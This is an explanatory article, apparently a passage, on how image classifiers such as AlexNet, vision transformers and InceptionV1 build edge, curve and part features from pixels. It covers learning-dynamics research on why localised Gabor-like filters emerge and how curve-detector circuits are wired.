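# How image classifiers build higher-level features from pixels

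## What an image classifier does with pixels

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "leopard", "cherry" or "grille". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in this arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. Researchers who examine trained networks find internal quantities that rise and fall with the presence of edges, curves, textures and parts of objects, even though no programmer specified what an edge, an ear or a wheel is.

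Researchers have traced these quantities in most detail in convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. AlexNet, a CNN that won a large image-recognition contest in 2012, is a convenient example because it is small by current standards and nearly all its dimensions are published. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It has eight layers with about 60 million adjustable numbers, and it sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

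AlexNet takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels as input. Each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, so the image is an array of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each of which is an input variable. Apart from resizing and cropping, the only preparation is subtracting each value's average over the training images. The array doesn't mark where an object begins or which pixels belong together. Moving a leopard ten pixels to the left changes most of the values around it, and a darker exposure changes nearly all of them, but the correct label is still "leopard".

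### Convolution and ReLU

A convolutional layer works with small grids of weights, known as filters or kernels. It lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, plus a constant (the bias). Take a 3 × 3 filter for a greyscale image, with a bias of zero:

```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
```

If the patch beneath it is black (0) in the left column and white (1) in the right, the left column contributes 0 and the three pixels in the right column contribute 1 each, so the sum is 3. The middle column has weight 0, so it doesn't affect the sum. On a uniform patch of brightness *c*, the sum is −3*c* + 3*c* = 0. On the reversed edge, with white on the left and black on the right, the sum is −3. The result therefore depends on the difference between the two outer columns. Adding the same brightness to every pixel doesn't change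 it, and halving the contrast halves it.

The sum then passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, *x*), so positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become 0. The dark-to-light edge still gives 3, but the reversed edge now gives 0, as a blank wall does. The output is the unit's activation. Adding a negative bias to the sum sets a threshold. With a bias of −2, for example, the activation stays at 0 until the contrast across the edge exceeds two thirds. Buckner notes in *Deep Learning*, a survey for philosophers, that the ReLU step is sometimes called the "detector" stage.

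AlexNet's designers chose ReLU for speed. In one of their tests, a small network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with an older, S-shaped function. But the network needs some nonlinear step in any case, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Without a nonlinear step, the eight layers would be equivalent to a single layer, and each class score would be just a weighted sum of the input values. Suppose we add a second filter with rows (1, 0, −1), the mirror image of the first. The two filters' outputs always cancel before the ReLU, but after it they add up to 3 for a dark-to-light or light-to-dark edge and to 0 on any uniform patch, which no single weighted sum of the nine pixels can do.

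The layer applies each filter across the whole image, using the same weights at every position. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, which it moves in steps of four pixels. Each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours and so has 363 weights, whereas a unit connected to the whole image would need 150,528 weights of its own. Each filter produces a map of activations, one per position, which forms one channel of the layer. Because the weights are shared, moving an object by four pixels shifts its activations by one position in the map, except near the borders.

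From the second layer on, the filters operate on the previous layer's activations rather than on pixels. A filter in AlexNet's third layer covers 3 × 3 positions and has one weight for each of the previous layer's 256 channels at each position, or 2,304 weights in total. It can therefore respond to a particular arrangement of whatever features those 256 channels detect.

### Pooling and receptive fields

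After some of its convolutional layers, AlexNet applies max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood of a channel. For example, if the columns of an image strip have brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the edge filter from above fits at four positions and gives 0, 3, 3, 0. Pooling the first three outputs gives 3. If the edge moves one column to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 3, 3 and the pooled value is still 3. If it moves one more column, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 3 and the pooled value drops to 0. Pooling therefore gives only a little invariance to position (an invariance is a response that stays the same when the image changes in a given way).

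Buckner describes a kind of pooling that takes the maximum over *different* filters, such as one for vertical lines and one for horizontal lines, so it responds to lines at either orientation. AlexNet pools only within each channel, so any tolerance of orientation has to come from the learned weights.

Filters and pooling steps together determine a unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that each layer widens the field by (*k* − 1) × *S* pixels, where *k* is the width of the layer's filter or pooling window and *S* is the product of the step sizes of all earlier layers. In AlexNet, the first layer's field is 11 pixels wide. The pooling after it adds (3 − 1) × 4 = 8 pixels, and the second convolution, where *S* is 8, adds (5 − 1) × 8 = 32, for a total of 51. The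 fields of the third, fourth and fifth convolutional layers are 99, 131 and 163 pixels wide. A unit in the first layer can respond to a bit of outline or a patch of colour, whereas the receptive field of a unit in the fifth covers more than half the area of the picture.

These figures are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a pixel's influence on a unit falls off from the middle of the field in a roughly bell-shaped curve, and that only a fraction of the theoretical field has any real influence.

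### The readout and the training signal

Two more layers of 4,096 units follow, with each unit connected to every unit in the previous layer. The last layer then computes 1,000 weighted sums of the final 4,096 activations, one for each category. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Because the scores are linear in the activations, the earlier layers must already have arranged the images so that weighted sums can tell the categories apart. To examine this arrangement, Krizhevsky and colleagues took several test photographs and retrieved the training images with the most similar sets of 4,096 activations. The matches to a dog or an elephant were dogs and elephants in various poses, and their pixels were generally not close to those of the original.

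Training adjusts the network's weights, which start as small random numbers. The network processes a batch of 128 labelled images, and for each image the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 6.9 if the network spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 categories, and about 0.7 if it gives the correct category a probability of one half. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus repeatedly to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and gradient descent moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative for a weight in the first layer depends on all the layers above it. AlexNet's training repeated this process for roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million images, which took five to six days on two graphics processors.

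The loss depends only on which of 1,000 labels is correct for each picture, and has no term for edges, fur or wheels. Krizhevsky and colleagues put the information in each label at 10 bits, which was too little to determine the network's 60 million parameters without considerable overfitting, where the network fits accidents of its training set. To reduce this, they also trained on shifted, mirrored and slightly recoloured copies of the images, and switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step.

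### Vision transformers

Vision transformers, a more recent family of classifiers, use almost no convolution. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels. A 224 × 224 image makes 196 of them, each with 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second learned vector for the patch's position. The vectors then pass through layers of attention. For every patch, an attention layer computes a set of weights over all the patches and uses them to mix information from the other vectors into that patch's vector. Unlike a filter's weights, which are fixed after training, attention weights differ from image to image, and any patch can affect any other from the first attention layer onwards. Between attention layers, a small network processes each vector separately.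 The readout uses one extra vector that belongs to no patch. Very little of this design reflects the layout of a picture, so the model has to learn even that the fifteenth patch lies directly beneath the first. This is a disadvantage when data are scarce. With only ImageNet's 1.3 million images and no strong regularisation (measures against overfitting), the transformers scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size. A transformer trained on 14 million images reached 85.3% accuracy on ImageNet, against about 88.5% for the best CNNs, and the largest transformer, trained on about 300 million, narrowly beat those CNNs. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, report that transformers have since replaced CNNs for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids with convolutional filters.

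### What "feature" and "emergent" mean

The word "feature" has at least three meanings in the literature. In statistics and machine learning, it often means an input variable. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, uses it this way when it says that some networks are unaffected by the order of "the features", meaning the pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim use it for a number inside the model, the output of a unit at one position. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, uses it for a property of the thing shown, such as the peak at the top of a letter A.

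In the worked example, the nine brightness values are input variables, the filter with its ReLU is a unit, and the dark-to-light boundary is a property of the picture. The distinction matters because a unit can match a property more or less closely. A single white pixel in the right-hand column of an otherwise black patch gives an activation of 1, though the patch hardly contains an edge. A painted stripe gives the same activation as the side of a real box.

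From here on, pixels are always input variables, and a feature is a property of images that some part of the model's internal activity tracks. That part may be one unit or a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's units. For example, each of AlexNet's class scores is a weighted sum of 4,096 activations.

A feature is emergent if the model acquired it in training and its designers neither built it into the architecture nor supplied it as a label. AlexNet's "leopard" score is not emergent, since "leopard" is one of the labels. Tolerance of small shifts is only partly emergent, because pooling provides some of it before training starts. Edge filters are emergent, since every feature extractor in AlexNet began as random noise, according to the slides that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) prepared for a talk on the network. Tolerance of changes in lighting also counts, because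 it is in neither the architecture nor the labels, although the designers recoloured the training images specifically to produce it. Calling a feature emergent here neither implies nor rules out that it is emergent in the stronger senses philosophers give the word.

### From designed features to learned ones

The idea of building up vision from local features predates learning them from labels. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, classified 233 of 303 cells as "simple". Light on one strip of a simple cell's receptive field raised its firing and light on the neighbouring strip suppressed it, much as in the 3 × 3 filter above. "Complex" cells also responded best to a certain orientation but were less sensitive to position. Fukushima's neocognitron alternated layers modelled on the two kinds of cell, with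 shared weights, and learned to tell a handful of digits apart without labels. Computer vision relied largely on hand-designed filters, such as derivative filters for edges and banks of striped "Gabor" filters for textures. CNNs trained on labels existed by 1989, but Yuille and Kersten recall that many researchers doubted them because other methods had done better on small datasets. AlexNet changed that. On test images from the 2010 edition of the contest, its first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, against 45.7% for the best published system, which used SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image patches. AlexNet's designers had specified no edge filters, but Dive into Deep Learning's *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* points out that some of the filters it learned in its lowest layer resemble the traditional ones.

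## How edge detectors form in the first layer

After training, many of AlexNet's first-layer filters were Gabor filters, small patches of stripes that fade out towards the sides. Later layers build curve detectors and more complex features out of these filters. Each Gabor filter is localised, meaning only the weights in one small region differ much from zero. It also responds best to stripes of a certain orientation and width. The classification loss has no term for any of these properties, so they must come from the images, the learning rule or the architecture.

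### Sparse coding of natural images

An early clue came from a model without labels. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether filters like those of the cat's simple cells would follow from describing photographs economically. They treated each small patch *I* of a photograph as a sum of patterns:

```
I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)
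```

All patches share the same patterns φᵢ, while the coefficients aᵢ differ from patch to patch. The learning procedure looks for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

```
E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]²  +  λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)
```

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a charge for using the patterns, where *S* is a function such as log(1 + *x*²), σ sets the scale and λ sets how much the charge matters. Suppose σ is 1. Two coefficients of 1 each then cost 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39. One coefficient of √2 has the same sum of squares but costs only log 3 ≈ 1.10. The objective therefore favours a sparse code, in which a few coefficients do most of the work for any one patch. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to find features in trained networks, descend from this idea.)

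Olshausen and Field took patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest and started 192 patterns at random values. For each patch, the procedure found the best coefficients for the current patterns. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the patterns slightly by gradient descent. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns were localised, oriented and selective for a certain scale. They were stubbier than the receptive fields of simple cells. Their average length was 1.3 times their width, compared with about twice for the cells.

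The small oriented patterns reflect something in the photographs, not just the sparseness term. When Olshausen and Field ran the same procedure on artificial images made from a few striped gratings, it recovered the gratings, and on images made from a few bright pixels, it recovered single pixels. Principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which the patches vary most, doesn't find the small oriented patterns because it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Its patterns stretched across the whole patch, and they looked the same when the photographs were replaced with random noise that had the same mix of coarse and fine detail.

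### Localised units in a network trained on labels

A classifier's loss has no sparseness term, so sparse coding can't by itself explain AlexNet's filters. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) designed a simple labelled task on which localised filters form anyway. They used synthetic images, whose statistics they could control.

Each image has 28 × 28 pixels and begins as a smooth random field *z*. The value of *z* at each pixel follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The correlation between two pixels falls off with their distance *r* as exp(−(*r*/ξ)²), where ξ is the correlation length. The brightness of a pixel is then

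```
x = ψ(g z) / Z(g)
```

Here ψ is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, *g* is the gain factor, and *Z*(*g*) is a constant that keeps the variance of each pixel at 1. With a gain of 0.1, ψ nearly doubles from 0.080 at *z* = 1 to 0.159 at *z* = 2, so the formula mostly rescales the field. With a gain of 3, ψ is already 0.997 at *z* = 1, so much of the image consists of nearly uniform light and dark areas with sharp edges between them.

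The two classes of images differ only in correlation length, which is 2.8 pixels in one and 5.6 in the other, so the task is to tell fine-grained images from coarse-grained ones. The network has 100 hidden units, each connected to all 784 pixels. Its architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, and the weights start as independent random numbers. Ingrosso and Goldt trained the network by gradient descent with a new image at every step, so it couldn't memorise a training set. It reached over 98% accuracy.

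About half of the hidden units became localised and served as detectors for the coarse-grained class. The other half developed wavy patterns that covered the whole image. To put a number on the difference, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio (IPR), a measure from quantum physics:

```
IPR(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ wᵢ²)²
```

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) of a unit's weights is 1/*n* if *n* of them have equal size and the rest are zero. It is 1 for a unit that depends on a single pixel, 0.11 for one that depends evenly on a 3 × 3 block, and about 0.001 for one that depends evenly on all 784 pixels. During training, the IPR rose for the localised units and stayed very small for the others.

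The localised units also spread out and together covered the image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, their weights strongly resembled the filters that a convolutional network learned from the same data. The fully connected network had in effect developed local units that repeated roughly the same pattern at different positions, two properties that a convolutional network has by design.

### The Gaussian control

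To find out which property of the images was responsible, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on a second set of images, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the original images of each class. Every pair of pixels therefore had the same correlation as before, but the new images had no sharp edges. The network did only slightly worse on them, and its units again split into two halves, but no unit became localised. All of them developed wave patterns, and the IPR stayed near zero throughout training.

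The two sets of images have the same pairwise correlations, so these correlations can't be what makes units localised. The cause must be higher-order structure, which involves more than two pixels and is visible here as sharp edges. The control also shows that the network can do well on this task without localised units.

The wave patterns come from the covariance between pixels. In these images, the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them, not on their position in the image. A covariance matrix with this property has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. If learning depends on the covariance alone, each wave in a unit's weights grows or shrinks at its own rate, and the few that come to dominate extend over the whole image. The covariance determines how strong each wave is in the images but not how the waves line up. At an edge, waves of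 many lengths line up so that they all rise at the same place. The Gaussian copies do not preserve this alignment.

The higher-order structure starts to matter only after some training. Ingrosso and Goldt trained a network with 8 hidden units on one-dimensional images of 400 pixels and compared its test error with a theory that treats the weighted sum in each unit as Gaussian. The theory matched the simulation for about 40,000 steps, or 100 per pixel. Its predictions then became wrong, just as the weights began to localise. Before that point, a network trained on the Gaussian copies did just as well on the original images as one trained on the originals. This fits a broader pattern in which networks tend to learn simple statistics first.

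The excess kurtosis of the weighted sums also changed at that moment, from close to zero to negative. To compute excess kurtosis, we shift and scale a variable to have mean 0 and variance 1, then take the average of its fourth power and subtract 3. The result is zero for a Gaussian variable and −2 for one that is equally likely to be −1 or 1. It is positive for a variable that is usually close to zero and occasionally very large.

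Ingrosso and Goldt then simplified the network to one unit and approximated its response by a cubic polynomial. Leaving aside the average over the two classes, the weights *w* change according to an equation of the form

```
dw/dt = A C w + B ΔT(w, w, w)
```

where *A* and *B* are coefficients and *C* is the covariance matrix. The array ΔT is the fourth-order cumulant. It contains, for every set of four pixels, the average product of their values minus the part that pairwise correlations account for, and it is exactly zero for Gaussian images. With both terms, the unit became more localised as the gain increased. When Ingrosso and Goldt kept only the first term, it didn't localise at any gain. They also broke the cumulant down into its main component patterns, which turned out to be localised bumps. The width of the unit's receptive field (here the pattern of its weights) closely followed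 the width of the leading bump.

### How one unit settles on one place

Since the images have the same statistics everywhere, it may seem strange that a unit should settle on one place. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out how this happens for a single unit with a ReLU. The unit learns to output 1 for images with long-range correlations and 0 for images with short-range ones. Early in training, and for large images, its weights approximately follow

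```
(2/τ) dw/dt = φ( Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w) ) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁) w
```

where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the two classes and τ sets the speed of learning. If each pixel has variance 1, the quantity inside φ is easy to interpret. Its entry for a given pixel is the correlation between that pixel and the unit's weighted sum, over images of the first class. The function φ, which Lufkin and colleagues call the amplifier, turns this correlation into a push on the pixel's weight. The second term mainly keeps the weights from growing without limit.

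The amplifier's important property is its shape, which depends on how the brightness of individual pixels is distributed. If every pixel is either −1 or 1, a correlation of 0.1 gives a push of 0.080 and a correlation of 0.8 gives a push of 0.818, so a correlation eight times as large gives a push about ten times as large. For Gaussian pixels, the push is proportional to the correlation, so it would be only eight times as large.

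With two-valued pixels, any region that starts with a slight advantage gains on the others. Its pixels correlate more strongly with the weighted sum, so their weights grow disproportionately, which raises the correlation further. The weights of nearby pixels grow too, because those pixels tend to have the same brightness, while the weights of distant pixels fall behind. This produces a bump whose position depends on the random initial weights. Lufkin and colleagues solved the equation numerically for 28 different starting points and compared the results with actual training runs. The predicted peak was at exactly the right pixel in 26 cases and far off in the other two. The bumps in the actual runs were also sharper than predicted, because the approximation breaks down once the weights have localised.

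The analysis predicts that a unit will localise if the excess kurtosis of the pixels is sufficiently negative, and will not if it is sufficiently positive. Simulations with two families of synthetic images matched this prediction, with very little variation across 30 random starts. Networks with ten hidden units followed the same pattern. An excess kurtosis of −0.93 produced sharply localised units, and 3.28 produced slow waves.

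Not every departure from a Gaussian distribution has the same effect, which refines the lesson of the Gaussian control. Lufkin and colleagues proved, under a mild technical condition, that a single unit never localises on images from an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian and distributions with far more extreme values. In one test, the unit learned a sine wave even though its weighted sum had infinite kurtosis.

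### Weights and the sensitivity of the output

Another line of research starts from the trained network and looks for a formula that its weights satisfy. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that a layer comes to give most weight to the patterns that most affect the network's output. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, extended the proposal to convolutional layers, where it takes the form

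```
WᵀW  ∝  Σ(images) Σ(patches) (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ
```

Each row of the matrix *W* is one filter. For AlexNet's first layer, *W* has 96 rows and 363 columns, so WᵀW is a table of 363 × 363 numbers. Its entry for two inputs is the product of their weights, summed over all filters. On the right-hand side, ∇*f* is the gradient of the network's output with respect to one patch. It lists how much the output would change if each of the 363 values changed slightly. Multiplying this list by itself gives another 363 × 363 table, and the average of these tables over patches and images is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. (The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the sum in the formula serves as well as the average.)

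The proposal is an ansatz, a formula that researchers assumed and then tested. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on photographs of faces. In a network trained to detect glasses, the first-layer matrix WᵀW developed a pattern shaped like glasses. On four other tasks, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation between this matrix and the AGOP was at least 0.97. In networks trained on ImageNet, Beaglehole and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 in every convolutional layer of AlexNet and of VGG13, a deeper CNN, compared with lower correlations before training. They also proved that the formula holds after one step of gradient descent from zero weights, under certain assumptions about the rest of the network.

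Their most telling experiment used a kernel machine instead of a neural network. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new image with the training images under a fixed measure of similarity, and it normally learns no features. Beaglehole and colleagues fitted one that compares images patch by patch, computed the AGOP of its predictions, used the result to reweight the pixels in each patch, and repeated the process. On photographs of house numbers, the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix resembled edge detectors. The matrix also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs, though it had not been fitted to them. Accuracy on the house numbers rose from 81.4% to 85.0%. Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that edge detectors come from the nature of the task rather than from a particular architecture. But their kernel machine also had locality built in, because it compares small patches.

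The AGOP explains less about individual filters than these correlations might suggest. Replacing a horizontal and a vertical edge filter with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, leaves WᵀW unchanged, although neither new filter is a plain edge detector. The formula therefore can't explain why individual filters have a single orientation. The gradients on its right-hand side also come from the trained network itself, so a match shows that the network's weights and sensitivities agree, but not why both favour edges.

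The formula can also fail. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of it for networks without nonlinear steps, in which WᵀW equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/*L* for a network of *L* layers. But they also gave a small counterexample with ReLUs. Consider the function max(0, *x*₁) + max(0, *x*₂), with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. A network with two hidden units computes it exactly if each unit reads one of the inputs:

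```
WᵀW = | 1  0 |        AGOP = | 1/2  1/4 |
      | 0  1 |               | 1/4  1/2 |
```

The 1/4 appears because both units are active for a quarter of the inputs. No positive power of the second matrix is proportional to the first, so the AGOP links two input coordinates that the weights keep separate.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative from the fact that the weights stop changing when training has converged. It applies to networks trained with weight decay, a penalty of strength λ on large weights:

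```
WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ
```

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *h*ᵢ is the layer's input for example *i*, and ∇ₕℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. The equation holds wherever the gradient of the penalised loss with respect to *W* is zero. In five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, it generally matched the weights better than the AGOP did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also explain why the AGOP usually comes close to matching the weights, and they constructed cases where the two are nearly uncorrelated. Like the ansatz, their equation describes the weights at the end of training, not how edge filters form during it.

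### From synthetic images to photographs

*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) tracked the first layers of AlexNet and two other CNNs during training on ImageNet. The excess kurtosis of the filters' weighted sums was close to zero at first, but between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps it rose sharply and then levelled off. Rough Gabor filters appeared in AlexNet during this rise, and the rest of training sharpened them. At AlexNet's original batch size, 10,000 steps would be only about one of its roughly 90 passes through the training images.

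Ricci and colleagues compared these filters with those from independent component analysis (ICA), which uses no labels and finds the weighted sums of pixels that are least Gaussian. On patches of ImageNet photographs, ICA produced filters similar to AlexNet's, whereas principal component analysis again produced patterns that extended over the whole patch. These results agree with the main finding of the synthetic experiments, that localised filters form when learning begins to depend on non-Gaussian structure.

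However, they differ in the kind of structure. As the units localised, the excess kurtosis of the weighted sums became negative in the synthetic images and positive in the CNNs. This fits the way the images look. In an image made of light and dark areas, a small region is usually all light or all dark, so a bump-shaped filter mostly gives one of two values. In a photograph, an edge filter gives values near zero in most places and large values at the occasional edge. ICA works in both cases because it only requires the excess kurtosis to be nonzero, whereas the single unit that Lufkin and colleagues analysed needs pixels with negative excess kurtosis.

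Training on the synthetic images also fails to produce oriented filters. Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that their units have no preferred orientation or phase (the position of the light and dark stripes within the receptive field), although AlexNet's filters have both. The theory of learning dynamics therefore explains why a filter is small, but not yet why it is striped. Ricci and colleagues say that finding a model of synthetic data that yields both localised and oriented filters is an open challenge.

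### What convolution builds in and what training adds

Fully connected networks can develop convolutional structure when trained on synthetic images, but Ingrosso and Goldt note that those trained to classify photographs don't develop it without extra measures, such as removing weights or adding special penalties. AlexNet has this structure built in. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), convolution, with its small filters and shared weights, encodes two properties of natural images, locality and translational invariance. Training determines the stripes' angle, width, colours and position within a filter's window.

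A small window helps partly by making learning faster. Ricci and colleagues studied synthetic data with a single non-Gaussian direction hidden among *d* input variables. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses one new example at each step, needs on the order of *d*³ examples to find that direction. A unit connected to AlexNet's whole input image would have about 415 times as many inputs as a first-layer filter, so if the same law applied, it would need about 70 million times as many examples. The real factor may be very different, since ICA found structure in photographs with less data than the theory suggested. But *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026), which analyzes unsupervised learning, also shows that large receptive fields can make learning impractically slow.

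Vision transformers can test whether orientation sensitivity develops with less built-in structure than a convolutional network has, although cutting the image into patches still imposes some locality. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained small transformers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across an animal's retina before birth. The models had no labels and learned only to give similar outputs for frames close together in time. Pandey and colleagues then showed them lines at ten angles and checked whether the activations in each layer became less alike as the difference in angle grew. In untrained models, no layer showed this pattern. After training, the early layers did, and more clearly in models that had seen more waves. Orientation sensitivity can therefore develop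 without convolution, labels or photographs, though the training data still contained edges, because the front of a wave is a moving edge.

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, used striped images at 36 angles to measure orientation tuning in large transformers pretrained on photographs, including the classifier DeiT III. The response of a typical selective unit fell to half its peak when the stripes turned by 15 to 40 degrees, much as in the primary visual cortex. In most of the models, a layer's overall sensitivity to orientation first rose with depth and then fell. In two DINOv3 models, which learn without labels, it peaked about a quarter of the way through the layers. Transformers therefore need not encode edges most strongly in the first layer, although one might expect this from CNNs. The training objective affected how sensitivity changed with depth more than model size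 did. In MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, sensitivity was still rising in the last layer.

Mohan and colleagues also tracked one model, trained to match images with captions, starting from its random initial weights. Some units passed their test for orientation selectivity even before training. Training increased the number of these units in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep layers. The shallowest layers reached their final state first. All of these results come from artificial stripes, so they don't show how the same units respond to edges in natural scenes.

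In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built an 11-layer network in which every layer first applies a fixed set of small striped filters, then combines their outputs using weights from principal component analysis. The weights are learned one layer at a time, without labels. Principal components failed in the earlier experiments, but Passi and colleagues point to work on image patches that fade out towards the sides, where groups of principal components together span Gabor-like filters. Pairwise correlations may therefore be enough once something else imposes locality.

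The early layers of their network responded to edges and colours, and the later ones to textures, shapes and objects. In a test of the last layer, people saw a group of images that strongly activated a channel, or a group that did the opposite, and had to pick the matching group from two others. They were right 87% of the time for a network that had learned from 10,000 images, 68% for an untrained one and 96% for a conventional network trained on the full labelled ImageNet dataset. The experiment shows that, given edge detectors, a simple rule without labels can produce features that people recognise. It can't explain how edge detectors form, because the striped filters were there from the start.

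## How later layers combine simple features into parts and objects

The weights of a first-layer filter are fairly easy to interpret because each one belongs to a pixel and a colour. In later layers, a weight connects two units, so we need to know what both units respond to before we can use the weight to understand how the network builds one feature from others. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. They traced several circuits, mostly by hand, in InceptionV1, a CNN trained on ImageNet. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the team, then at OpenAI, understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

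### From edges to curves

The circuit the team studied most closely builds curves from edges over the first five layers. The first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast filters. The Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite signs, like the two mirror-image 3 × 3 filters in the worked example. A unit in the second layer adds the activations of several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including both members of such pairs. It therefore responds to an edge at a certain angle whichever side is darker, and still responds if the edge shifts slightly.

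The third layer has 3 × 3 filters, which combine edges at neighbouring positions. For example, a unit with positive weights for horizontal edges at three positions in a row detects a short horizontal line. If the orientation turns slightly from one position to the next, the unit detects a tiny curve. About a quarter of the units in this layer are line detectors. Others respond to corners or tiny curves, and one responds to very small circles.

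The fourth layer, called 3a, contains larger curve detectors. The fifth, 3b, contains ten units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Their preferred angles have some gaps between them. Units that respond to curves at two orientations help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later used a sparse autoencoder to find more curve detectors in the gaps.

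### How the weights make a curve detector

The weights connecting a curve detector in layer 3a to one in layer 3b form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. The network applies two filters in succession, and the grid is their product, ignoring the ReLU between them. If the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc with the shape of the curve. A small piece of curve running in the right direction at any point on the arc raises the 3b detector's weighted sum.

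When two units prefer opposite orientations, like "(" and ")", the weights along the curve are negative, so a piece of curve that bends the wrong way lowers the sum. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows this for four detectors at right angles to one another.

The negative weights matter because the early curve detectors in the third and fourth layers also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees away from their preferred orientation. The team calls these responses echoes, and the curve detectors in 3b no longer have them.

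Negative weights can remove an echo. Suppose the "(" detector in 3a gives 10 for "(" and 2 for ")", while the ")" detector gives the reverse. A unit in 3b that only adds up the "(" detector's activations at five points would give 50 for "(" and 10 for ")", so the echo would remain. If the unit also subtracts the ")" detector's activations, the sums become 5 × (10 − 2) = 40 for "(" and 5 × (2 − 10) = −40 for ")". The ReLU then turns −40 into 0.

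The ten curve detectors in layer 3b use roughly the same pattern of weights, turned to ten different angles, so rotating a curve in the image has about the same effect as passing each detector's activation to the next. Olah and colleagues call this property equivariance. Convolution guarantees it for shifts of the image, but nothing in InceptionV1's architecture requires it for rotations, where it emerged during training.

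### Testing a curve detector

The team ran its most detailed tests on one of the ten units, 3b:379. Before the ReLU, this unit's activation averages about −200 across the dataset and is positive in only 11% of cases. The number of cases falls exponentially as the activation rises. The images with the highest activations contain curves close to the preferred shape. Weaker activations come from curves that are too flat or slightly rotated, and the most negative values come from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

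Many of the images at the top of the range show clocks. To test whether unit 3b:379 detects clocks, the team multiplied each activation in 3a by its weight to the unit, which gives that activation's contribution to the sum. The contributions came from the curves in the images.

One member of the team then labelled more than 800 images by hand, a fixed number from each range of activation, without seeing their activations. The four groups, "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", had clearly different activations. But across the whole dataset, most images that would be labelled as curves seem to produce a weak activation or none. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. A strong activation is therefore good evidence of a curve, but these labels don't show that a weak one means there is no curve.

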